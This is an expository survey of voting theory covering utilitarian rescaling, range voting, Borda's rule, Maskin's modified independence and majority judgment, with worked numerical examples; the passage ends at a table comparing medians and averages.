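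Peitler and Schlag also require that the group's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the rule treats people alike, and that it respects any preference that some people hold and nobody opposes. They prove that if independence holds in full and menu independence holds only for comparable options, the only possible rule rescales each person's utilities over the menu. If instead menu independence holds in full and independence holds only for comparable options, the rule must rescale over all possible options. Both results require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

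To show that the weights are equal, the proof of the first result starts with three people and three options, where each option is the best for one person and the worst for the other two. Exchanging two people has the same effect as exchanging two options, and the conditions together imply that the planner must be indifferent between the three options. The planner's utility is a weighted sum, so the weights must be equal. The proof then adds three such options to any other menu, matching each person's best and worst options there. The new options are comparable to the old ones, so adding and removing them doesn't affect the ranking, and the weights on that menu must be equal too.

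In Arrow's 1951 example everyone ranks z last, so z isn't comparable to x and y. Rescaling utilities over the menu lets the winner change from y to x when z leaves. Rescaling over all possible options keeps z at the bottom of the scale, so y still wins. The second version resembles Hillinger's fixed scale, but someone has to decide which candidates are possible. Including a tyrant who will never stand shrinks the gaps between the real candidates, especially for the voters who fear the tyrant most.

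### What rescaling costs

Rescaling ignores how much more one person has at stake than another. For example, two people might value x at 51 and y at 50, while a third values x at 0 and y at 100.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, each | 51 | 50 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 100 |
| **Raw total** | **102** | **200** |
| **Rescaled total** | **2** | **1** |

Rescaling turns gaps of 1, 1 and 100 into three gaps of 1, so x wins, and person 3 loses 100 units so that the others can gain one each. If we add an option z that is worth 0 to persons 1 and 2 and 50 to person 3, the rescaled gap between x and y becomes small for persons 1 and 2, and y wins by 2.96 to 2. How well the rescaled utilities reflect strength of preference therefore depends on whether the list includes an option bad enough to reveal it.

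*Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids this dependence on z by rescaling over only the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries for which no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Everyone prefers y to z, so z is not on the frontier, and x wins by 2 to 1 with or without z. Arrow had called the ordinary 0-to-1 sum "extremely unsatisfactory" because removing such an option could change the result. The narrower scale avoids that problem, but here it does so by always choosing the majority's favorite.

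The raw totals are a fair standard only if the three people's units are comparable. Peitler and Schlag give an example where gains share a common unit, dollars, but adding them up may still be the wrong test. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists measure a buyer's gain as the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. With separate prices, students gain $10,000 in total and adults gain $61,250. With one price, students gain $2,500 and adults gain $80,000, so the combined gain is higher with one price, at $82,500 compared with $71,250.

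Peitler and Schlag divide each group's gain by what it would be if the firm charged only its production cost, which is zero here. Moving from separate prices to a single price then lowers the students' rescaled gain from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, separate prices give the higher total. Rescaling gives a dollar less weight when it goes to the group with more to gain overall. That is an error if a dollar does the same good in both groups, but may be a correction if it doesn't.

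### Equal range or equal variance

Another way to give voters equal influence is to equalise the variance of each person's utilities instead of the range. Variance measures how far the utilities typically lie from their average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to weigh the theories against one another, but they intend the argument to apply to comparisons between people as well.

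They object that equal ranges favour anyone who divides the options into two groups. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal ranges make the lie as bad on one theory as ten billion lives of agony on the other, so Sophie must tell the truth.

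The same can happen with voters. In the table below, one voter divides six candidates into two camps, while two other voters each have a favourite, a least favourite and four candidates in the middle. To equalise variance, we divide each voter's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
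| Voters 2 and 3, each | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total, equal ranges | 1 | **2.2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, equal variances | 2.00 | 6.12 | 5.44 | **6.87** | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Equal variances without E and F | 2.31 | **5.68** | 5.12 | 5.61 | | |

If each voter's utilities are rescaled to have equal ranges, B wins. If they are rescaled to have equal variances, D wins, because the two voters with a clear favourite count for more. But if E and F withdraw, B wins under equal variances too, although neither E nor F had any chance of winning. Under equal ranges, the other four candidates' totals are the same with or without E and F, because E and F are comparable to those four. Variance, unlike range, depends on the number of middling candidates, so under equal variances a party could change a voter's influence by nominating more of them.

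One argument for equalising variances is geometric. A voter's utilities can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A voter who is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where the coordinates are equal and has no influence on the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure influence by distance from that line. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving voters equal influence means giving them equal variances. If distance instead means the largest difference in any single coordinate, the same argument leads to equal ranges. They find straight-line distance more natural but admit that it isn't obviously correct. A second argument, based on equalising how much each theory can expect to gain from slightly more weight, also favours variance.

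They also show that any such method produces cycles if we apply it separately to each choice. With two options, every such method becomes majority rule, which cycles with Condorcet's three voters. They recommend fixing each person's scale once, across all the choices that person might face. This has the same difficulty as rescaling over all possible candidates, because nobody knows the full list.

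### Adding and removing candidates

Organisers can exploit a voting rule whose result depends on which candidates are listed. Menton (2018), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, studied a version of range voting in which the count rescales every ballot to span the full range of scores. In one example, with scores from 0 to 2, seven voters score candidates a, b and c at 2, 0, 0. Four voters give 0, 2, 0 and four give 0, 1, 2. Candidate a wins with 14 points to b's 12 and c's 8. If c withdraws, the count raises the last group's score for b from 1 to 2, and b wins by 16 to 14.

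Menton then asked whether an organiser could plan such changes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

| Organiser's aim | Range voting, scores unchanged | Rescaled range voting |
|---|---|---|
| Make a candidate win by adding others | Impossible | Possible, but NP-hard to plan |
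| Stop a candidate from winning by adding others | Possible and easy to plan | Possible, but NP-hard to plan |
| Make a candidate win by removing others | Possible and easy to plan | Possible, but NP-hard to plan |
| Stop a candidate from winning by removing others | Impossible | Possible, but NP-hard to plan |

Menton counts this as an advantage of rescaling, but in the first and last rows rescaling makes an impossible manipulation possible, though difficult. NP-hardness also concerns the general problem with any number of candidates. An organiser who knows how people will vote and has ten candidates to add or leave out has only 1,024 combinations to try. If voters rescale their own scores, ordinary range voting is open to the same manipulations.

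Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, compared 44 standard ways of interfering with an election under seven rules, including rescaled range voting. They worked out which kinds of interference always succeed or fail together. They did not study how often real elections would be open to such interference.

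### Maskin's modified independence

The economist Eric Maskin also weakens independence so that strength of preference can count, but he keeps ranked ballots. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he accepts that independence has a good purpose, to stop a weak candidate from splitting another's vote. In his example, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, though 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If the voters who rank Rubio first move him to last place, Kasich wins.

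Maskin's modified condition requires the group's order of x and y to be the same in two profiles if every voter ranks x and y the same way in both and places the same number of candidates between them. In his example, no voter changes the number of candidates between Kasich and Trump, so the condition rules out plurality. The condition allows the group's order to change when a voter moves a third candidate into or out of a position between x and y.

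He argues that this number is evidence of how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another. Suppose an observer knows a voter's ranking of x, y and z and has no prior reason to expect one candidate to be liked more than another. If z is in the middle, the gap between x and y is the whole distance from the voter's best candidate to the worst, but if z is above or below both, the gap is only part of that distance. So the expected gap is larger when z is in the middle.

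Borda's method satisfies the modified condition, because the difference between a voter's points for x and y depends only on how many candidates the voter ranks between them. Maskin proves that it is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition and Arrow's other conditions, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, rewards a candidate who rises on a ballot, and meets a mild condition on combining electorates.

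However, a new candidate can still change the winner under his condition. Suppose 55 voters prefer y to x and 45 prefer x to y, so y wins. Then z enters, and the 55 rank y, x, z while the 45 rank x, z, y. Borda's method now elects x by 245 points to 210. Maskin doesn't count z as a spoiler because nobody ranks z first, but supporters of x would still have good reason to nominate z.

Maskin gives three reasons for not using utilities directly. First, an observer can check a ranking by offering the person a choice, but no comparable test exists for strength of preference. Second, lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, which he thinks have little moral relevance to choosing between candidates. Third, voters who report utilities have reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options. The second objection applies to relative utilitarianism, since Dhillon and Mertens and their successors start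 from preferences over lotteries. The third applies only to raw scores, because rescaling leaves voters nothing to exaggerate when there are two options.

With three candidates, Borda's method is the same as relative utilitarianism with every voter's middle candidate fixed at 0.5. In Brandl's example it gives f, g and h four points each, whether h is worth 0.1 or 0.9 to both people. Relative utilitarianism ranks h last in the first case and first in the second if both people report h's value honestly. If they both report 0 to help their favourites, f and g tie and h comes last, even when h is worth 0.9 to each of them.

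## The case for range voting and its critics, from 2000

Harsanyi, Dhillon and Mertens asked how a planner should weigh people's interests. In 2000 Smith proposed range voting for public elections, and in 2005 Hillinger argued more generally for score ballots.

### The proposals of 2000 and 2005

Smith offered range voting as a substitute for adding up voters' true utilities. One dishonest voter could badly distort that sum by claiming an enormous utility for one candidate, so range voting limits the scores. Smith also wanted voting to be cheap and simple, because one vote so rarely matters. He therefore rejected second rounds and preferred methods that count votes by addition alone. With 12 candidates, a polling station using range voting reports 12 totals. Under the Hare rule, which eliminates candidates one by one, it must either send in every ballot or report how many voters chose each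 of up to 479 million rankings.

Hillinger defended a whole family of rules, which he called utilitarian voting. It includes approval voting, range voting and the version he preferred, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. Three conditions define it:

- Use of a voting scale: the method has a scale with a lowest and a highest score.
- Cardinal aggregation: the outcome depends on the simple sums of the candidates' scores.
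- Voter sovereignty: each voter may give any candidate any score on the scale.

Traditional methods break the last condition. Plurality has a scale of 0 and 1, but a voter can use the 1 only once. Hillinger compares this to sorting sticks by whether they are longer than a metre, but allowing only one to be classed as longer. German pollsters who ask people to rate politicians from −5 to +5 let them give a 5 to as many politicians as they like, and teachers don't mark a class of 30 by giving 30 points to the best student, 29 to the next and so on down to 1.

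Hillinger could think of no argument against voter sovereignty. Kim's work on honest voting later provided one, because a ballot with fewer permitted scores can get more accurate information from voters who would exaggerate on a full scale. The second condition needs more defence, since it simply requires that scores be added. The three conditions describe utilitarian voting but give no reason to prefer totals to alternatives such as medians.

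To illustrate the drawback of restricted ballots, Hillinger imagines 35 voters who rank three candidates a, b, c, another 30 who rank them c, b, a, and 20 who rank them b, c, a. If first, second and third places earn 1, 0 and −1, b gets 20 points, c gets −5 and a gets −15. Candidate b also beats both rivals head to head, and a loses to both. Yet plurality voting elects a, with 35 votes. In a runoff between a and c, c would win by 50 to 35, because the 20 voters who put b first prefer c to a. Hillinger miscounts and says that a would win. His complaint still has some force, because b is the best candidate on points and head to head but is eliminated in the first round.

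### What the count guarantees

Voting theorists also judge rules by criteria for how the result should change when ballots or candidates change. Range voting meets many of these criteria because it totals each candidate's scores separately.

- Monotonicity: giving a candidate a higher score can't make that candidate lose, because it raises one total and leaves the others alone.
- Participation: casting a ballot that scores x above y can't turn a win for x into a win for y, because it increases x's lead over y.
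- Consistency: a candidate who wins in each of two districts also wins in the two combined, because the leads add up.
- Clones: a party can't gain or lose by nominating a double whom every voter scores the same as the original, because the double gets the same total and the other totals don't move.
- Safety of the favourite: a voter never needs to score a favourite below another candidate, because raising the favourite to the top score takes no points from anyone else.

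The Hare rule lacks several of these properties. In one of Smith's examples, a district of 192 voters and another of 13 each elect A, but B wins if officials count them together. In the larger district, B is eliminated before C. In the combined count, B gains five votes from a weaker candidate, so C is eliminated first and all of C's votes pass to B. In another example, 150 voters rank the candidates C>A>B, 99 rank them A>B>C, 50 rank them B>C>A and 49 rank them B>A>C. One more voter prefers A>B>C. If this voter votes honestly, B is eliminated first and C beats A. If the voter puts B first, A is eliminated first and B beats C, an outcome the voter prefers.

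Range voting can lose consistency too if officials rank candidates by average score and allow voters to mark "no opinion". Suppose each of two districts has 100 voters. In the first, ten voters give A a 5 and the rest mark "no opinion" on A, while everyone gives B a 4. In the second, everyone gives A a 2, while ten voters give B a 1 and the rest mark "no opinion" on B. A has the higher average in both districts, but B has the higher average overall, 3.7 to 2.3.

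All of these guarantees concern what is on the ballots. Smith shows that when voters are strategic, a result can still go against everyone's real preferences. In the example below, polls rank six candidates in the order A to F, and each row represents a quarter of the voters. The voters use Smith's strategy of comparing each candidate with the average of those higher in the polls.

| Utilities of | A | B | C | D | E | F | Top scores go to |
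|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | −10 | −1 | −10 | B |
| Group 2 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 10 | −1 | 10 | A, C, D, E, F |
| Group 3 | 2 | 1.99 | 1 | −15 | −1 | −15 | A, E |
| Group 4 | 1.99 | 2 | 1 | −15 | −1 | −15 | B, E |

E wins with the top score from three quarters of the voters, although every voter prefers C to E. This couldn't happen under Laslier's rule, because a voter who approves every candidate they prefer to the poll leader can't approve E without also approving C.

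Another weakness of range voting is that any points a voter gives to a second choice help that candidate beat the voter's favourite. Smith found the same weakness in the Bucklin system, which seven American states used from 1912. If no candidate had a majority of first choices, officials added in the second choices. Most voters listed only a first choice to avoid helping a rival, and every state eventually dropped the system.

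### Conditions that lead to the sum

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two candidates that always gives a result, treats voters and candidates alike, and responds when a voter moves towards one candidate. Hillinger restated these conditions for scores and found that range voting meets them, but he could not prove that no other rule does. One of his restated conditions already refers to total scores. Range voting is not the only rule that meets the conditions as May worded them, since a count that squared every score before adding would also treat voters and candidates alike and respond to every change.

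In *Voting with Evaluations* (working paper 2015, journal version 2018), Macé found conditions that exclude such rivals. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the rule ranks candidates by comparing their lists of scores, with one score from each voter. Let u and v be two such lists.

- Anonymity: if u ranks at least as high as v, it still does after the voters change places in the same way in both lists.
- Strong Pareto: if no voter's score is lower in u than in v, and at least one voter's is higher, u ranks above v.
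- Continuity: for any u, the lists that rank at least as high as u form a closed set, and so do the lists that rank no higher. Small changes in scores therefore can't make the ranking jump.
- Separability: if some voters score both candidates the same, the ranking of the two doesn't depend on what those scores are.
- Contraction invariance: if u and v tie, they still tie after we multiply every score in both by the same number between 0 and 1.
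- Symmetry invariance: if u and v tie, they still tie after we replace every score s with 1 − s.

With at least three voters, range voting is the only rule that meets all six conditions, and each one is needed. The first four imply that the rule converts each score by some continuous increasing function and adds the results. Contraction invariance then leaves only powers of the score, such as its square or square root, and symmetry invariance leaves only the score itself. For example, if the rule adds squared scores, a candidate with 1 and 0 from two voters ties with one who has 0.6 and 0.8, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Replacing each score s with 1 − s gives 0 and 1 for the first candidate and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second. The squares now add up to 1 and 0.2, so the tie is broken.

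Macé defends symmetry by treating a score of s as a vote of s for the candidate or of 1 − s against. When the scale has a finite number of grades, strong Pareto and a condition called compensation are enough to require ranking candidates by total score. Compensation requires a candidate's standing to stay the same if one voter raises the candidate by one grade and another lowers them by one. Such exchanges can turn any list of scores into any other with the same total, so equal totals must tie. The condition also applies to verbal grades, where it assumes that one voter's step from "poor" to "fair" offsets another's step from "excellent" to "very good". Someone who shares Arrow's doubts about comparing people will reject compensation for the same reason they reject the sum.

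In *Formal utilitarianism and range voting*, Pivato (2014) started from what ballots can express. His theorem applies to electorates of any size and uses six conditions. The definitions used here for the last five follow *Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*, a summary by the Center for Range Voting.

- Anonymity: the result depends on which ballots people cast, not on who casts them.
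- Neutrality: renaming the candidates renames the winners and has no other effect.
- Reinforcement: if two separate groups of voters would choose the same winners, so does the combined group.
- Overwhelming majority: if enough copies of one group join the electorate, that group's winners win, and the other voters can only break ties among them.
- No minority overrides: the rule does not let a single voter always change the outcome.
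- Maximal expressiveness: the rule is the most expressive of those that meet the other conditions. One rule is at least as expressive as another if it allows all of the other's ballots and gives the same results whenever voters use only those.

Pivato (2011), in *Variable-population voting rules*, had shown that reinforcement and neutrality together imply a rule that gives candidates points for each ballot and adds them up. The overwhelming majority condition makes the points behave like ordinary numbers, so enough small advantages outweigh a large one. The ban on overrides limits how many points a ballot can put between two candidates, so we can shift and shrink every ballot to fit between 0 and 1. With three candidates, a plurality ballot becomes 1, 0, 0, a Borda ballot 1, 0.5, 0, and an approval ballot might be 1, 1, 0. Range voting allows all of these and every other list of numbers between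 0 and 1, so it is the most expressive rule. Without the ban on overrides, voters could write numbers of any size, a rule Pivato calls formal utilitarian voting.

Pivato's expressiveness condition is the nearest formal counterpart to the maximum-information property, but it captures only part of it. It formalizes the idea that a ballot should let voters do everything a more limited ballot does, with the same effect. It doesn't measure the amount of information, and it can't rank two rules that get different results from the same ballots, such as a total and a median. It also doesn't involve strength of preference, and votes in the 2011 paper are signals with no assumed structure. Macé notes that Pivato's theorem doesn't separate range voting from rules that convert the scores before adding them. If officials squared the scores, a voter who wanted to give a candidate 0.25 could write 0.5,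 so the ballot would be just as expressive. But voters who wrote down their true utilities might elect a different candidate than under range voting. The condition therefore concerns how voters can affect the totals, while the maximum-information property also concerns what they reveal about their preferences.

Smith's own uniqueness theorem takes incentives into account. For c candidates, it requires a voting system to let even strategic voters express continuously varying information about at least c − 1 pairs. Range voting meets this condition because a voter who has separated the two frontrunners can still score everyone else freely. But a voter who also scores the other candidates strategically will use only top and bottom scores, so the theorem doesn't show that strategic voters have any reason to use the middle scores available to them.

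### When a majority's favourite loses

The most common objection to range voting is that a candidate can lose despite being the first choice of more than half of the voters.

| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 51 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **718** | **360** | **459** |

A wins, although 51 voters put C first and only nine put A first. C would win under plurality or the Hare rule and is the Condorcet winner, beating A 51 to 49 and B 51 to 40.

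Smith argues in defence that A does more good overall. If A wins instead of C, the 51 lose two points each, or 102 in total, while the other 49 gain 361 between them. He accepts that even a candidate whom 51 per cent of voters like least should win if they dislike that candidate only slightly and the other 49 per cent care a great deal.

Delegates to Hillinger's constitutional convention, who are equally likely to turn out to be any of the future voters, would make the same choice. If C wins, a delegate has a 51 per cent chance of an outcome worth 9 and a 49 per cent chance of one worth 0, an average of 4.59. If A wins, the outcome is worth 7 or 9, and the average is 7.18. Hillinger describes plurality as a rule for delegates who want the best chance of the largest gain regardless of risk. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor had used a similar argument in 1969 to support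 majority rule, but they considered only two options. Hillinger says that with more options they would have arrived at approval voting. As before, the argument assumes that a point is worth the same to every voter.

A majoritarian can accept that assumption and still object that each citizen is entitled to an equal say, and that caring more about the result doesn't earn anyone a larger one. May's theorem supports majority rule on these grounds when there are two options. Vandamme (2023), in *The Right to Expressive Voting Methods*, favours score ballots but shares some of these doubts. He notes that people may have strong preferences because they are racist, and sees no reason to think that extreme voters are more affected by a decision than moderate ones, or more often right. Smith would have to count such preferences at full strength, because he defines the best result as the one with the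 highest total utility.

The Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* answers that a majority can get its way under score voting if it wants to. In Smith's election, the 51 give C 459 points and the other 49 can give A at most 441, so C would beat A if the 51 all gave A a 0. Against the scores in the table, lowering A from 7 to 1 would be enough, since C would then win by 459 to 412. If some of the 51 lowered A to 0 and the rest kept it at 7, C would win if at least 38 lowered it, and 37 would produce a tie. A would therefore win only if at least 15 of the 51 kept it at 7.

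This is a good answer to the charge that range voting lets a minority overrule a determined majority, but it fits poorly with Smith's defence. Smith recommends range voting because it can elect A, while the Center reassures critics that the majority can elect C. The winner depends on how many of the 51 realise that giving A a 7 could defeat their favourite. Hillinger expects voters to be more sincere when there are several candidates than when there are two, and in that case he prefers the range winner to the Condorcet winner. Only evidence from voters can show whether he is right about their behaviour.

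### A right to expressive ballots

One can also defend score ballots without appealing to election outcomes. Wodak (2019), in *The Expressive Case against Plurality Rule*, found arguments about better outcomes more contentious than reformers admit, and based a case against plurality on what voters can express instead. Vandamme, a political philosopher, goes further and argues that citizens have a right to an expressive voting method, which governments must provide unless they have a stronger reason not to.

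Vandamme's argument starts from the right to express political preferences on important issues. Ideally, a democracy would hear everyone's full opinion before deciding, but this would take too long in a large country. A ballot is a substitute, so it should allow as much expression as possible while remaining quick to use and count. He considers the objection that citizens can already write, protest and petition. He replies that governments can ignore those forms of expression but must count votes, and that for many people voting is the most accessible way to take part.

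Vandamme ranks common ballots by how much they let voters express. From least to most expressive, they are a vote for a single candidate, open party lists, rankings, and grades for every candidate. However, he doesn't think expression outweighs everything else. Suppose a referendum offers three kinds of basic income and the option of none, and each voter picks one. "None" could win with 30 per cent, against 25, 23 and 22 per cent for the others, although 70 per cent want some form of basic income. This ballot is more expressive than a yes-or-no question but represents people's preferences less well. Vandamme therefore also asks whether a method gives voters equal weight, whether they can understand it, and what it costs.

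Vandamme argues that grading gives voters little incentive to vote tactically, because those who give points only to their favourite lose their say among the other candidates if the favourite fails. This is a good argument against giving points to only one candidate, but not against exaggeration. A voter can give the top score to several candidates and the bottom score to the rest, which is usually the best ballot in a large election. Vandamme concedes that on wide scales strategic and extreme voters may have more influence than sincere and moderate ones. He thinks sincere voters may still be better off than under plurality, where tactical voters also have an advantage.

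The main difficulty with using Vandamme's argument to support range voting is that it concerns the ballot more than the count. He bases the right on the principle that key decisions should reflect citizens' preferences, and those of the majority when citizens disagree. In Smith's election, adding up the scores elects A against the wishes of 51 voters. A different count of the same ballots could give the majority its choice. *Score voting*, an encyclopedia article, describes one that Clay Shentrup, a co-founder of the Center for Election Science, proposed in 2014. The two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and the one more voters scored higher wins. In Smith's election the finalists are A and C, and C wins by 51 to 49. Voters express just as much under this count, but giving their favourite the top score is no longer always safe, because a favourite who becomes a finalist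 and loses may have kept out a compromise candidate who would have won.

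## Majority judgment and the use of medians, from 2007

In majority judgment, voters grade every candidate in words, and the candidate with the highest median grade wins, so officials don't need to add anything up. The median is the middle grade when a candidate's grades are listed from best to worst. Balinski and Laraki (2007) proposed the method in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* as a practical way around Arrow's theorem. They credit the key idea to the British scientist Francis Galton, who observed in 1907 that a majority of voters will think any estimate other than the middle one is either too high or too low.

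### How the count works

Voters answer a specific question, such as what kind of president each candidate would make, by giving each candidate a grade from a fixed list that runs from "Outstanding" to "To Reject". Officials list each candidate's grades from best to worst and take the middle one, called the majority grade. With an even number of voters, they take the lower of the two middle grades.

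*Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) gives the example of a jury of six at a Paris university that ranked six students for doctoral fellowships in 2015. The table shows four of the students, with the majority grade in bold.

| Student | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent | **Excellent** | Excellent | Very good |
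| B | Excellent | Very good | Very good | **Very good** | Very good | Good |
| C | Excellent | Excellent | Very good | **Very good** | Good | Passable |
| D | Very good | Good | Good | **Good** | Good | Passable |

A comes first and D comes fourth, but B and C tie on "Very good". To break the tie, officials remove one copy of the majority grade from each list and find the new majority grade. Both students still have "Very good". After a second removal, B has "Excellent, Very good, Very good, Good" left and C has "Excellent, Excellent, Good, Passable". The lower middle grade is "Very good" for B and "Good" for C, so B ranks higher. A head-to-head vote would have reversed this order, because three jurors graded C above B and only two graded B above C. Under majority judgment, two candidates stay tied only if their lists of grades are identical.

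In large elections, officials can use a shortcut to break a tie between two candidates. They find the share of voters who gave each candidate a better grade than the majority grade, and the share who gave a worse one. The candidate with the largest of these four shares wins if it is a "better" share and loses if it is a "worse" share. In 737 ballots from a French poll before the 2012 presidential election, François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a majority grade of "Good". Hollande had 45.05 per cent above it and 43.28 per cent below, while Bayrou had 34.06 per cent above and 40.71 per cent below, so Hollande ranked higher. Removing middle grades one by one gives the same result, because Hollande's middle grade rises to "Very good" while Bayrou's is still "Good".

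### A shared language instead of numbers

Like range voting, majority judgment meets Arrow's conditions when voters submit grades. Each candidate has a sequence of majority grades. The first is the median of the candidate's grades, and each later one is the median after one copy of the previous majority grade is removed. Ranking candidates by comparing these sequences in dictionary order can't produce a cycle. The order of any two candidates depends only on their own grades.

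If every voter grades x above y, the voters who give y at least its majority grade all give x a higher grade, and there are enough of them to make x's majority grade higher than y's. There is also no dictator, because if one voter grades x "Good" and y "Fair" but everyone else, at least two people, grades x "Fair" and y "Good", then y wins.

The count uses only the order of the grades, so nobody has to decide how much better "Good" is than "Fair". In Sen's terms, the method needs comparable levels but not comparable units, so "Good" must mean roughly the same thing to every voter. Suppose three voters grade x "Excellent", "Good" and "Fair", and y "Very good", "Excellent" and "Poor". y wins, by "Very good" to "Good". If the first voter had the same opinions but stricter standards, and called y "Fair", y's median would fall to "Fair" and x would win. Balinski and Laraki, like Morreau, prove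 that Arrow's impossibility returns if voters don't share a grading language.

Balinski and Laraki argue that voters share an understanding of what the grades mean. In a 2007 trial in the French town of Orsay, voters in three precincts used each grade about as often in one precinct as in the others. But averages over hundreds of voters could match even if individuals understood the grades differently, as long as each precinct had the same mix of strict and lenient graders. Their comparison with ranked ballots is more persuasive, since two voters who both rank a candidate first may disagree about how good that candidate is even more than two voters who give the same grade.

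Balinski and Laraki also distinguish grades from utilities. A judge can dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. Left-wing French voters were delighted when the conservative Jacques Chirac defeated the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002, but most would probably have graded Chirac "Fair" or "Poor" whoever his opponent was. If voters grade on merit in this way, a candidate's withdrawal leaves the other grades unchanged, but if they adjust their grades to the field, majority judgment loses independence just as range voting does. Jennings (2010), in *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, doubts that voters can grade purely on merit, because most people can probably think of someone so good or so bad that their candidacy would change how they graded everyone else.

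### The case against adding grades

To add grades, officials must first turn them into numbers. Suppose there are two voters and three grades, numbered 2, 1 and 0. Candidate A gets 2 and 0, and candidate B gets 1 and 1, so they tie. If officials number the top grade 3 instead, A wins by 3 to 2, and if they number it 1.5, B wins by 2 to 1.5, though the voters' opinions haven't changed. Majority judgment compares median grades, which with two voters means each candidate's lower grade. B's is the middle grade on the scale and A's is the bottom one, so B wins under all three numberings.

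The same problem could have affected the fellowship jury. If the five grades count for 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B beats C by 18 to 17. If "Excellent" counts for 6 instead of 4, C wins by 21 to 20.

Balinski and Laraki argue that totals make sense only if every step on the scale means the same amount. In diving, for example, raising a mark from 9 to 9.5 is much harder than raising one from 4.5 to 5. Danish schools try to solve the problem by numbering their grades 12, 10, 7, 4, 2 and 0. Balinski and Laraki object that range voting gives its numbers no meaning apart from their contribution to the total. They also prove that, among continuous rules that give each candidate a single final grade, only those that pick the grade at a fixed rank, such as the highest, lowest or median, are unaffected by every relabelling that keeps the grades in order.

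Smith (2013), in *"Measurement theory" and its mis-application to attack Range Voting*, rejects this use of measurement theory. He had already argued that the meaning of a score is its effect on the result. On that view, voters using a range ballot know what each number will do, and a voter who knows that the top grade counts for 3 instead of 2 can mark the ballot differently. The renumbering argument is therefore strongest when voters choose words and officials decide afterwards how many points each word gets.

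Medians also depend on the scale, though in a different way. Suppose x gets "Good", "Good" and "Poor", and y gets "Excellent", "Fair" and "Poor". Then x wins, with a median of "Good" to y's "Fair". If the ballot had offered a single grade in place of "Good" and "Fair", the medians would tie and y would win the tie-break. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method meeting their conditions avoids all such reversals. They can't happen if, when each candidate's grades are sorted from best to worst, one candidate's are at least as good as the other's at every position and better at one or more. In the 2012 poll this was true of 34 of the 45 pairs of candidates.

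### What exaggeration can achieve

Under range voting, any voter who hasn't already given a candidate the top score can raise that candidate's total. A median is harder to change. If a candidate's majority grade is "Fair" and a voter has given "Good", raising that vote to "Excellent" doesn't change the majority grade, because "Good" was already above the median.

Suppose five voters give a candidate 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The median is 5. The voters who gave 5, 3 and 1 could raise it, and those who gave 9, 7 and 5 could lower it, which makes six ways for one voter to move the result. All five voters could move the average in either direction, which makes ten. In general, Balinski and Laraki count at most n + 1 possibilities for a median of n grades and 2n for an average. With the median, a voter who wants a candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to some target can do no better than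 to vote honestly and give that target.

Elections compare candidates, however, so voters may care more about who wins than about any one grade. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method of their kind removes the incentive to exaggerate in this case, but that medians halve the opportunity. Suppose A leads B by "Good" to "Fair", and a voter prefers B. If the voter can raise B's median, they must have graded B "Fair" or worse. Since they prefer B, they must have graded A below "Fair", so lowering that grade further doesn't change A's median. Likewise, a voter who can lower A's median can't raise B's. Under range voting, the same voter can often raise B's score and lower A's.

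Using medians protects the honest voters in the earlier example, where 40 of 100 voters exaggerated. B won on totals, but A, the choice of the 60 honest voters, wins on medians by 10 to 6.

Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, replies that the protection weakens when the leading candidates share a majority grade, as he expects they often will. The result then depends on how many voters graded each candidate above or below that grade. Voters who prefer A to B have a reason to put A above the shared grade and B below it, and those who don't know what it will be are safest giving A the highest grade and B the lowest. Laslier also cites probabilistic studies in which both majority judgment and range voting were highly manipulable. Balinski and Laraki resampled ballots from polls and trials and found that majority judgment resisted manipulation better than plurality, approval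 voting, Borda's method and point totals. The conclusions differ partly because each depends on the electorate the researchers assume.

### Beating a candidate whom almost everyone prefers

The most striking fault of medians appears in an election with 101 voters.

| Voters | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| **Median** | **2** | **3** |
| **Average** | **2.99** | **2.01** |

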